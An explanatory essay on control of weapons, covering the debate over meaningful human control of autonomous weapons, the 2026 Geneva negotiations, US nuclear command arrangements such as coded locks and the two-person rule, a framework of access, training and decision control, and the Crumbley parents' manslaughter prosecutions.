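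Miller also argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, so programmers have to give them physical substitutes. His example is a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other two-legged figures. A soldier who is trying to surrender with a rifle still on his back fits that description. A person on the scene could see that he was surrendering, but the programmer would have had to anticipate this case. Miller contrasts war with chess, where the board, pieces and rules are fixed and known. In war, nobody can precisely define in advance the situations to which the legal principles will apply.

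Advocates of control over individual attacks also worry that the word "attack" might be defined too broadly. If an hour's search of 20 square kilometres counts as one attack, a month's search of a province might too, and a single human judgment could then cover hundreds of strikes.

Wood replies that the requirement would forbid weapons that hardly anybody objects to. Missile defences on ships, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks, often work without a human in or on the loop, because no human could react in time. Some armed forces have used such systems for decades. The requirement might even forbid weapons with no autonomy. A shell that scatters several warheads could count as making several individual attacks, and the gunner cannot know exactly what will be below when it opens. Wood adds that "attack" in the law of war can mean a larger combined effort,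 not only a single strike.

Missile defence makes it hard to justify one rule for all weapons, but it doesn't show that the anti-tank weapon is acceptable. A missile defence protects a small space, and very few civilian objects fly at a ship at the speed of a missile, so a simple target profile picks out almost exactly the right targets. The crew is also usually nearby and can switch the system off when friendly aircraft are expected. None of this is true of a weapon that searches farmland for tanks. Even air defences can hit the wrong target when their profile is too broad, as the Patriot's was when its crew shot down the British Tornado.

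His point about scattered warheads is weaker, because campaigners can define an individual attack as one use of force, with any number of warheads, against a target or group of targets that a person has in view. Under that definition, the shell passes the test if the gunner knows what is in the area where the warheads will fall.

Some of the disagreement may also be about terminology. Wood quotes Heather Roff, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, who denies that meaningful human control was ever a demand for direct physical control. She says it is about "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans", which sounds much like the policy loop.

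Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, offer a way to keep a strict rule without banning missile defences. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that the amount of control people need depends on the weapon and its use. They work with a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which has five levels:

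1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person has to approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

The stricter levels apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States can make exceptions only through an international agreement that lists them. For each exception, states must be convinced that people can still do three things: prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, answer for the result, and make the moral decision about other people's lives and property. A ship's missile defence is an obvious candidate for level four. The anti-tank weapon is at level five, so its supporters would have to persuade other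 states that a commander can do all three things before launch.

This scheme is a better answer to Wood than insisting on control over every attack, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control and still allows missile defences. But its levels, like the loop terms, measure only people's opportunity to decide. An operator who approves a hundred strikes by reflex is at level three, while a commander who studies the map for a day before launching the anti-tank weapon is at level five, even though she has probably thought harder about whom she might kill. The three tasks partly correct for this, because an operator who approves everything won't prevent an unlawful attack. An assessor should therefore check the tasks as well as the level.

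### Weapons that learn in use

Limits set in advance are useful only if the weapon behaves as the commander expected. Suppose the anti-tank weapon adjusts its own target profile during the mission. It destroys a bulldozer, its software records a success, and it becomes more likely to strike similar objects. If the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle rises from 10% to 40%, the expected number of mistaken strikes at night rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The commander could not have known this when she launched the weapon, because the 10% came from tests done before the mission.

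Wood accepts this problem. He treats people's ultimate control over a weapon's program as a crucial assumption of his argument, and he says this assumption rules out weapons that can learn in the field.

Miller is more lenient because he thinks people may keep some control over a weapon that learns. Whether that control is enough depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, how much force it carries, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data is, how close civilians are, and what is at stake in the war. A drone with a small charge that flies a few kilometres over trenches, long after civilians have left, might be acceptable even if it learns.

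The two philosophers reverse positions on weapons that nobody can override, which Miller would prohibit and Wood would not. Each position makes sense given where the philosopher locates control. Wood relies on decisions made before launch, which can become outdated as the weapon learns. Miller wants a person to be able to intervene during the mission, and that person could in principle stop a weapon that has learned something dangerous.

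In practice, though, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, which is harder when the weapon no longer behaves as it did in training. So Miller's solution also depends on how predictable the weapon is, but less than Wood's does.

Miller and Wood might both accept a weapon that learns only between missions, if a person could override it. Miller suggests that unpredictability may be low if the weapon cannot update itself during a mission. To satisfy Wood, engineers would probably have to remove the ability to learn in the field, because a setting that switches it off leaves the capacity in place. The armed forces would then have to test each new version before using it. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, each version would need about 300 more trials without an error, which would make frequent updates expensive.

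Miller also warns against mistaking better performance for moral progress. A weapon that learns to hit fewer civilians has become better at using physical signs as a proxy for innocence. It still has no concept of innocence, so it may fail again when the enemy changes uniforms.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", which could mean a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it repeatedly. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states said in September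 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

The rolling text of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A version from earlier that year, which Wood quotes, also required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. A commander could meet that requirement before launch if she knew her weapon and the area well, but it would be hard to meet with a weapon that learns during its mission. "Context-appropriate" is vague enough for almost everyone to accept. Wood could say that good limits are appropriate for an anti-tank weapon at night, and Human Rights Watch could say that only control over each attack is appropriate when lives are at stake.

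The experts met in March and late August 2026 and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Wood's anti-tank weapon appears to fit this description, even if a commander sets its limits carefully.

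Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds the description only partly successful. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor might find a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons strike it, and the combination may change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that people cannot always tell beforehand which components make up the weapon system. This makes it harder to rely on limits set in advance, because a commander can calculate the error rate of one weapon with known sensors, but not of a combination that forms after she has given her orders.

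Supporters of a treaty were divided over the report. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that it did not reflect all the progress in the talks but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 was more alarmed. Its article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that phrases about human control and protection had disappeared from the text.

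The next step was the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. Fifty states, led by Ireland, wanted it to order 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that opposed a timetable for binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the conference the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

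Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the last night. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters first gave up a plain "protocol", which would have been binding, for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

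The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

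The Swiss have a point, since the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to draft one. But Løvold is right that Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules at the end, and he thinks states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. For now, a government that launches a weapon it cannot recall must follow the existing law of war, which sets no explicit limit on how long before a strike a person may make the last decision.

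## How the three kinds combine and conflict

Different people often hold the three kinds of control over a weapon. An armourer holds the key to the rack, a soldier knows how to fire the rifle, and a commander gives the order to fire. To judge a claim of control over such an arrangement, an assessor has to know whether the three kinds can exist separately.

For one person and one pistol, each kind can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. (All three come in degrees, but a plain yes or no is enough here.)

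| Access | Training | Decision | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A competitive shooter who lives alone takes her pistol out of her safe when a burglar breaks in. |
| Yes | Yes | No | An armourer, who is an excellent shot, issues pistols to guards but has no say in what they shoot at. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A woman who has never fired a shot takes her pistol out of her safe and decides whether to shoot a stranger. |
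| Yes | No | No | A clerk who has never held a gun keeps the only key to a store of pistols and issues them when told to. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A marksman picks up a pistol that anyone in the house could have taken, and decides whether to shoot. |
| No | Yes | No | A soldier in a firing squad shoots on command, with a rifle that the armourer issues and takes back. |
| No | No | Yes | A guest who has never fired a shot picks up a pistol from a table and decides whether to shoot. |
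| No | No | No | A small child finds a loaded pistol under a cushion and pulls the trigger. |

All eight combinations of having or lacking access, training and decision are possible, so having one kind of control does not guarantee having another. A pistol is still dangerous when all three are absent, because a child can still kill someone with it.

While the pistols are in the armourer's locker, she can prevent every shot by keeping it shut. Access control therefore includes a veto, which is part of decisional control. She loses the veto when she hands the pistols out, and the table describes her position after that.

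### Deciding without reach or skill

Deciding to fire a gun seems to require that someone can reach it, though not necessarily the person who decides. If a woman has forgotten the combination of her safe, she can intend to shoot the stranger at her door, but her intention has no effect on the pistol inside. She lacks *access*, the ability to use the pistol, but may still have *access control*, the power to settle who can use it. A guest who picks up a pistol from a table has access without access control. If the woman's husband were instead upstairs with the pistol and would do whatever she shouted, she could decide on a shot without having access herself.

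Skill is harder to separate from decision. Suppose a beginner with a gun hits a person at twenty metres one time in five. If she decides not to shoot, which takes much less skill than hitting a target, that person is almost certainly safe from her. If she decides to shoot him, four in five of her shots go somewhere she did not choose. At two metres she might hit him nearly every time, with no more training. An untrained person's decision therefore counts as control to the extent that the outcome follows it.

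Decisional control requires the part of training that teaches a person roughly what the device will do. A child who thinks the pistol is a toy chooses to pull the trigger without choosing to shoot anyone.

### Control through other people

Suppose a platoon commander with a broken arm orders a rifleman to fire at a machine gun on a ridge. She controls the soldier through his training, his habit of obedience and the penalties for disobeying, but she controls the rifle only as far as he carries out her decisions. If he has a 95% chance of hearing the order, a 98% chance of then obeying it and a 60% chance of hitting the target when he fires, her order succeeds about 56% of the time.

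This is still control of the weapon, though indirect. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Henderson*, saying that a man could control guns he never touched if their holder followed his instructions. But a rifleman can refuse an order to fire, perhaps because he sees children beside the machine gun. He might also fire when the commander has told him not to.

An assessor should therefore ask what happens if the commander says yes to firing and the soldier refuses, and what happens if she says no and he wants to fire. The military would call his refusal a failure of *positive control* and his unauthorised shot a failure of *negative control*.

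US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, quantifies part of positive control. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes its definition of this measure as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when directed. That corresponds to the first two steps in the rifleman's case, hearing the order and obeying it.

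### How the United States divided control of nuclear weapons

President Truman took little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that General Leslie Groves drafted the directive, and the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved it. Truman could have stopped the bombing, but Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Truman halted further atomic attacks. The chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.

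Truman protected his power to decide by controlling access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic bombs in the custody of a civilian commission. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who possessed one could detonate it. When the Defense Secretary asked about military custody in 1948, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Two months later, the National Security Council adopted a written policy that the decision to use the bombs belonged to the president.

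By the late 1950s the U.S. armed forces had many of the country's nuclear weapons, some of them at allied bases in Europe. President Eisenhower also gave certain commanders advance authority to use them against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. At a German airfield, American inspectors found a nuclear-armed aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

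In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. A memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

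1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The last aim would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

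He also pointed out that the code could be kept at any level of command. If a distant headquarters kept it, the weapon would not work unless headquarters sent the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon kept it, the weapon would be as ready as before but no better controlled.

A lock can also have a useless code. AMU Edge describes a 2004 memo in which Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command once set the launch codes at all Minuteman missile silos to eight zeros to save time in a war. If he was right, the codes gave almost no protection against the crews.

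The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) separates three layers of such a system in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. The hardware is the lock, the software is the rules about who holds the codes, and the "wetware" is the people. He considers the rules more important than the lock, and the people more important than either.

### Who holds what today

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. Senior military leaders may advise the president, but the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that they must then transmit and carry out the order. Some estimate that the network carrying these orders has 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

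Knight-Boyle explains that the president's card, the "biscuit", has a code that only proves the holder's identity to a command centre. The centre then broadcasts a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. President Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. He still had the authority to order a launch, but he might have had trouble proving that an order came from him.

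The missile crews have the skill and the launch keys. Wiese says in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that they train every month. An officer quoted there compares the code to cocking a single-action pistol, after which the crew still has to pull the trigger. Two officers do that by turning their keys at the same moment. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

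People who work with the weapons also need a security clearance, a medical evaluation and an interview, followed by periodic reviews. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a two-person rule for access to a weapon, which requires at least two certified people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other.

The president has control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not operate them. The crews who operate them have control through their training, but they have no authority to choose a target. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command have much of the control over access because they supply the codes.

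### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires a nuclear weapon to always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never to detonate otherwise. Feaver calls the conflict between these demands the *always/never dilemma*. If an enemy thought a surprise attack could make the American arsenal unusable, it would have a reason to attack first. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could start a nuclear war. Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thinks political leaders have asked the military to do the impossible.

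Some measures create no conflict between the two demands. Many weapons have sensors that prevent detonation until the weapon has undergone the motions of a real flight, which guards against accidents without requiring another person's approval. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident. These limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, and do not cover the chance that people will send those signals without authority.

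Giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons makes retaliation more likely if the president is dead or out of reach, but it also lets a confused commander start a war. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson narrowed these orders, and the last known formal authority of this kind ended in 1992. Submarine crews were still technically able to launch without an outside code until 1997. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states that delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endanger stability.

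The term "positive control" can be confusing. Wiese uses it for the ability to launch when the president orders it, and "nuclear surety" for the ability to prevent other launches. The Department of Defense uses "surety" for safety, security and control together, and in its discussion of custody, "positive control" includes keeping a weapon secure. Its *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) applies the term "use control" to measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. An assessor who hears that a weapon is under positive control should ask whether this means it will fire when ordered or that nobody can steal it.

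Even perfect positive and negative control would not prevent a bad authorised order. A president warned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide, and the forces would carry out a mistaken order as reliably as a justified one. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 essay, considers whether subordinates might slow an unreasonable order by refusing it as illegal or by plain insubordination. It expresses serious doubt that legal refusals would now act as a check.

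### Positive and negative control of autonomous weapons

Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, applies the military terms "positive control" and "negative control" to autonomous weapons in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. She argues that the law of war gives commanders positive and negative obligations that match the two kinds of control. For an anti-tank weapon that searches for its own targets, positive control would mean that it attacks the tanks its commander authorised, and negative control would mean that it attacks nothing else. Raising the sensor threshold improves negative control but weakens positive control.

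Roff thinks the central dispute is about delegation. Commanders may give some tasks to subordinates, so people need to settle which tasks commanders may give to a machine. She compares autonomous weapons with sling stones and nuclear missiles, which nobody physically controls after release either.

The comparison with nuclear missiles is limited because a missile crew enters the target before launch, while the anti-tank weapon selects targets afterwards. Negative control of the anti-tank weapon therefore has to last throughout its search, when there may be no officer to check a code or withhold a key. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, addresses part of this problem. It calls for a person to start the system while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and for some means of timely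 intervention, though another system may provide it.

Her approach does not make autonomous weapons easy to justify. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises another of her papers, which argues that commanders' duty to make legal judgments seriously limits the use of such weapons. The paper also rejects systems that learn.

### What a second person adds

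The two-person rule shows how strengthening negative control can weaken positive control. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.01 probability of acting without authority and a 0.05 probability of being unavailable. If a launch requires two people and their failures are independent, the chance that both act without authority is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the chance for one person. But an authorised order now fails if either person is unavailable, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, almost twice the 0.05 for one person.

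The American missile force reduces this conflict by having spare crews. Knight-Boyle explains that each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two, and that "votes" from any two crews are enough to launch. One rogue crew cannot launch alone, and three crews that refuse cannot prevent a launch. The same invented figures give these results:

| Who has to act | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Chance that an authorised order fails |
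|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two people together | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Any two of five crews, with two people in each | 0.0000001 | 0.0004 |

With five crews, both risks are far lower than with one person, though whoever chooses the number of votes required must still trade one risk against the other. Requiring three crews instead of two would make an unauthorised launch even less likely, but would raise the chance that an authorised order fails from 0.04% to about 0.8%.

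In this calculation, an officer who refuses on principle counts the same as one who is ill. Even if six officers in three crews conclude that an order is a terrible mistake, the other two crews can still launch. The president therefore has more control over the missiles than over any one crew, and each officer has less power to stop a launch.

All the figures also assume that people's errors are independent. If the correlation between two people's errors is ρ, and each acts without authority with probability *p*, the chance that both do so is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.01, a correlation of 0.1 raises the risk about elevenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011. With a correlation of 1, the risk is 0.01, and the second person adds no protection.

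Correlated absences have the opposite effect on an order that requires both people. If the two are always absent together, the chance of failure falls from 0.0975 back to 0.05. But correlation among the five crews increases both risks, because a spare crew is useful only if it is available when the others are not.

Two people might make the same error because a forged order deceives both, or because one intimidates the other. They may also agree to ignore a rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports two cases in which missile officers deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of them slept. The rules allowed one officer to nap, but only with the door closed. In each case, two officers were officially on duty, but only one was awake to notice an intruder.

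Better selection can reduce both risks. Wiese reports that screening is meant to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Suppose screening lowered each person's chance of unauthorised action from 0.01 to 0.005 and of unavailability from 0.05 to 0.04. Assuming independence, the chance that both people would act without authorisation would fall to 0.000025, and the chance that at least one would be unavailable would fall to 0.0784. But screening for obedience can weaken a crew's judgment. Feaver asks whether people in the chain of command would recognise an authenticated order as legal, since the military also trains them to refuse illegal ones.

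### When one kind can make up for another

One kind of control can make up for a lack of another if it removes the need for it. Locking a gun in a safe makes up for a family's lack of shooting skill as long as nobody needs to shoot. A beginner can make up for poor aim by deciding not to fire at a distant target. A coded lock on a bomb makes up for uncertainty about what the pilot carrying it will decide, because he cannot use the bomb without the code.

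When one kind of control is needed but missing, the others cannot replace it. Keeping a pistol in a safe does not improve the owner's aim after she takes it out, and her good judgment does not restrain a thief who has stolen it. Training cannot make up for a bad decision either, since a skilled shooter who decides to shoot the wrong person is more likely to hit him.

A lock also doesn't stop someone who is authorised to open it. This is probably why household locks seem to do little to prevent suicide among adult gun owners. It is also why coded locks on nuclear weapons cannot correct a president's judgment. Requiring another person's approval could help, but it would add another way for a justified order to fail. Feaver instead favours reforms that give the president and advisers more time to think without making the weapons unusable in a crisis. His examples are better communications and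 missile defences, which are more expensive.

Feaver warns that stricter locks and rules can backfire. If they stop people from doing their jobs, those people have a reason to find work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. He calls this the "paradox of control". An assessor should therefore watch how crews work on an ordinary night as well as read the procedures.

Removing the crews would end their work-arounds. Feaver says engineers have been able to automate the entire launch sequence for decades, but that every generation of leaders has considered this extremely foolish. An automatic system would not fall asleep or refuse a valid order, but there would be no crew to question a false one.

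## Judging partial control and who answers for harm

The president, the crews and the suppliers of the codes share control of an American nuclear missile, so no single person has complete control of it. Control over more ordinary things is usually partial too, though not always because several people share it.

### Four ways to fall short

Suppose a farmer keeps a shotgun in a steel cabinet. He has the only key and he alone decides when to use the gun, but he has never fired it. He has control over access and decision but lacks training, so he needs practice rather than a better lock.

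A man learns to shoot and locks his shotgun in a cabinet, but keeps a rifle behind the kitchen door because the cabinet is full. He has all three kinds of control over the shotgun, but his access control is incomplete because it doesn't cover the rifle. It would also be incomplete if both guns were in the cabinet but he locked it only at night.

The farmer might instead lock up both guns but forget to turn the key one night in twenty. His control then covers them both but is unreliable. A burglar who comes once will probably find the cabinet locked. But if the farmer forgets at random, a teenager who tries the door 30 nights in a row has a 79% chance of finding it open at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). An assessor who visits on one night will probably miss this problem, whereas anyone who walks into the kitchen can see a rifle left behind the door.

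The farmer might also share the guns with his brother. Each has a key, the brother is the better shot, and they decide together when to shoot foxes. Together they may have as much control as one careful owner, but they lose some of it if each assumes the other has locked the cabinet. People also divide control on purpose, as in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Dividing control is therefore not a fault in itself, but someone has to be responsible for the tasks that either person could leave to the other.

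### Why a single score misleads

People comparing several arrangements may be tempted to give each a single number. The table below gives four owners invented scores out of ten for each kind of control over a pistol at home.

| Owner and pistol | Access | Training | Decision | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, pistol in a safe | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| Expert, pistol on the bedside table | 1 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
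| Occasional shooter who takes sleeping pills, pistol with a trigger lock | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Occasional shooter, pistol in a safe | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 6 |

The first three owners have the same sum, although a visiting child could fire the expert's pistol but not the beginner's. The sum doesn't show which kind of control is missing. Adding the scores also treats a point of access as equal to a point of training, and nothing about pistols justifies that. If the assessor counted training double, the sums would be 19, 27, 24 and 29, and the beginner would drop to last place even though neither the guns nor their owners had changed.

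Taking the lowest score shows the beginner's lack of skill and the expert's lack of a lock. But it hides the strengths of the last two owners by giving them both a 6, even though one of them has a better lock and thinks more clearly at night.

A safer method is to rank by *dominance*. One arrangement dominates another, and so counts as more controlled, if it is at least as good on access, training and decision and better on at least one of them. The occasional shooter with a safe dominates the beginner, who is equal on access and decision but less skilled, and also dominates the owner with the trigger lock. But this method cannot rank the occasional shooter against the expert, who has more skill but much less control over access.

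To compare arrangements by dominance, an assessor only has to rank them on each kind of control, without deciding how much of one kind makes up for a lack of another. But this leaves many pairs unranked. If scores on the three kinds were independent and never tied, one arrangement in a pair would dominate the other only a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³). The actual share is probably higher, since people who are careful about locks tend to be careful about training too.

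When neither of two arrangements ranks above the other, anyone choosing between them must decide which kind of control matters more for the purpose. In a house with a toddler, access matters more. That is a judgment about the household, and the assessor should state it, because adding the kinds of control into a single score would include the same judgment but hide it.

### More control is not always better

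Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, divides control more finely, into five dimensions: whether a thing follows one's wishes or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Control is also more robust when it holds across a wider range of circumstances. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in the rain and when tired, while a poor driver may need a dry road and a good night's sleep.

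With five independent dimensions, dominance would settle only one comparison in sixteen, so distinguishing more dimensions makes ranking harder. Nyholm's list also omits who else can use the technology. A marksman whose pistol lies on a table in a crowded house could do well on all five dimensions until somebody else picked it up. Nyholm allows that there may be more dimensions, and access is a good candidate.

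He also questions whether people should always want more control. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order immediately. A passenger on a motorway says "stop", and the car brakes in the middle of traffic. A car that first looked for a safe place to pull over would have given the passenger less direct control but kept them safer.

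For Nyholm, the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. People admire self-control, or a violinist's control of the instrument, partly for its own sake. Controlling another adult is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. He therefore sees a dilemma in robots that look and act like people. Losing control of them might be dangerous, but keeping complete control would symbolise one person's control of another. He suggests building such robots only with a very strong reason.

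Chin and colleagues cite a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that people should want considerable but limited control over AI systems. Controlling everything such a system does would defeat the purpose of having one. Vacek also doubts that controlling other people is wrong by default. Nyholm accepts that parents may control their children to some extent, and Vacek extends the point to employers and generals, whose roles both require and limit control over others. For example, a general may order a soldier to hold fire but may not choose the soldier's religion.

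Vacek's reply is convincing about these roles and suits weapons well, since a commander needs a rifleman to stop shooting when told but does not need to control the rifleman's breathing. But Vacek does not say how much control is "considerable", so an assessor has to work that out from the role.

### Losing control at one level

Chin and colleagues point out that control can also fail at one level and survive at a higher one. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. If a platoon is defending a ridge and its machine gun jams, the gunner has lost control of the gun, but the platoon may still hold the ridge with rifles. The opposite can happen if the gunner hits everything he aims at but the enemy takes the ridge from the other side. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a person or group, so attackers who take the ridge gain control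 of it as the defenders lose it.

Distinguishing levels of control is useful, but it gives officials an easy excuse, because after almost any failure they can find some higher level at which control survived. A police chief whose officer has lost a pistol can say that the city is still safe. A claim of control should therefore state from the start who has control, at what level and for what period. If the department claimed that its officers control their pistols, the safety of the city does not make that claim true.

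### The Crumbley prosecutions

A criminal case in Michigan involved both control of a gun and control of a child. On 30 November 2021, Ethan Crumbley, who was 15, took a semi-automatic pistol to Oxford High School, near Detroit, and killed four students and wounded seven other people. Prosecutors charged his parents, James and Jennifer Crumbley, with four counts each of involuntary manslaughter.

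According to KTAR's *Parents of Oxford school shooter can face trial, court says*, the charges rested on the parents' failure to secure the gun and to address their son's mental health needs, which they had ignored. Prosecutors alleged that the parents had kept the pistol in an unlocked drawer in their bedroom, and at trial they pointed to its cable lock, which was still in its packaging. The pistol belonged to the boy's father, but Bridge Michigan's *Michigan Court of Appeals find parents of Oxford shooter can stand trial* describes it as a present to the boy from his parents. If so, they gave him the gun as well as failing to keep him away from it.

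Michigan lawmakers were still considering a safe-storage law in March 2023, so prosecutors had to rely on the general law of manslaughter. The state's Court of Appeals had already upheld the manslaughter conviction of a parent whose child got hold of a gun at home, in *People v. Head* (2018). But the Crumbleys' son had killed on purpose, and their lawyers argued that his choice broke the causal link between their conduct and the deaths.

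The same court rejected this argument before trial in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (Murray, 2023). On the morning of the shooting, school staff had called the parents in about their son's drawings, which showed a gun and the words "the thoughts won't stop". The court reasoned, as the Associated Press (2023) reported, that the killings would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun or had taken him home that day. It also found that the son's decision to shoot "was foreseeable based on an objective standard of reasonableness", as quoted by Scripps News. The judges stressed that prosecutors had a fairly low threshold to meet at that stage, and left it to a jury to decide whether the parents had caused the deaths.

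Separate juries convicted both parents on all four counts in 2024, and each is serving 10 to 15 years. They were the first parents in the United States to be convicted by a jury over a mass shooting by their child. Both sought new trials, arguing that prosecutors hid agreements with key witnesses, according to WEMU's *Crumbley conviction challenge headed to Michigan Court of Appeals* (2025), but a judge refused in June 2025. The Michigan Supreme Court then declined to release Jennifer Crumbley during her appeal, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025).

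The judges heard oral arguments in both appeals on 8 December 2026 and will rule later. ABC News' *Oxford High School mass shooter Ethan Crumbley's parents ask that their convictions* (2026) sets out the arguments. Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer objected that the trial judge had told jurors about a parent's civil-law duty to control a child, although her son had planned the shooting in secret. James Crumbley's lawyer argued that the court had wrongly excluded records of the boy telling a psychiatrist that he hid his struggles from his parents. The prosecutor replied that the case was about the parents' "own gross negligence", not responsibility for their son's actions.

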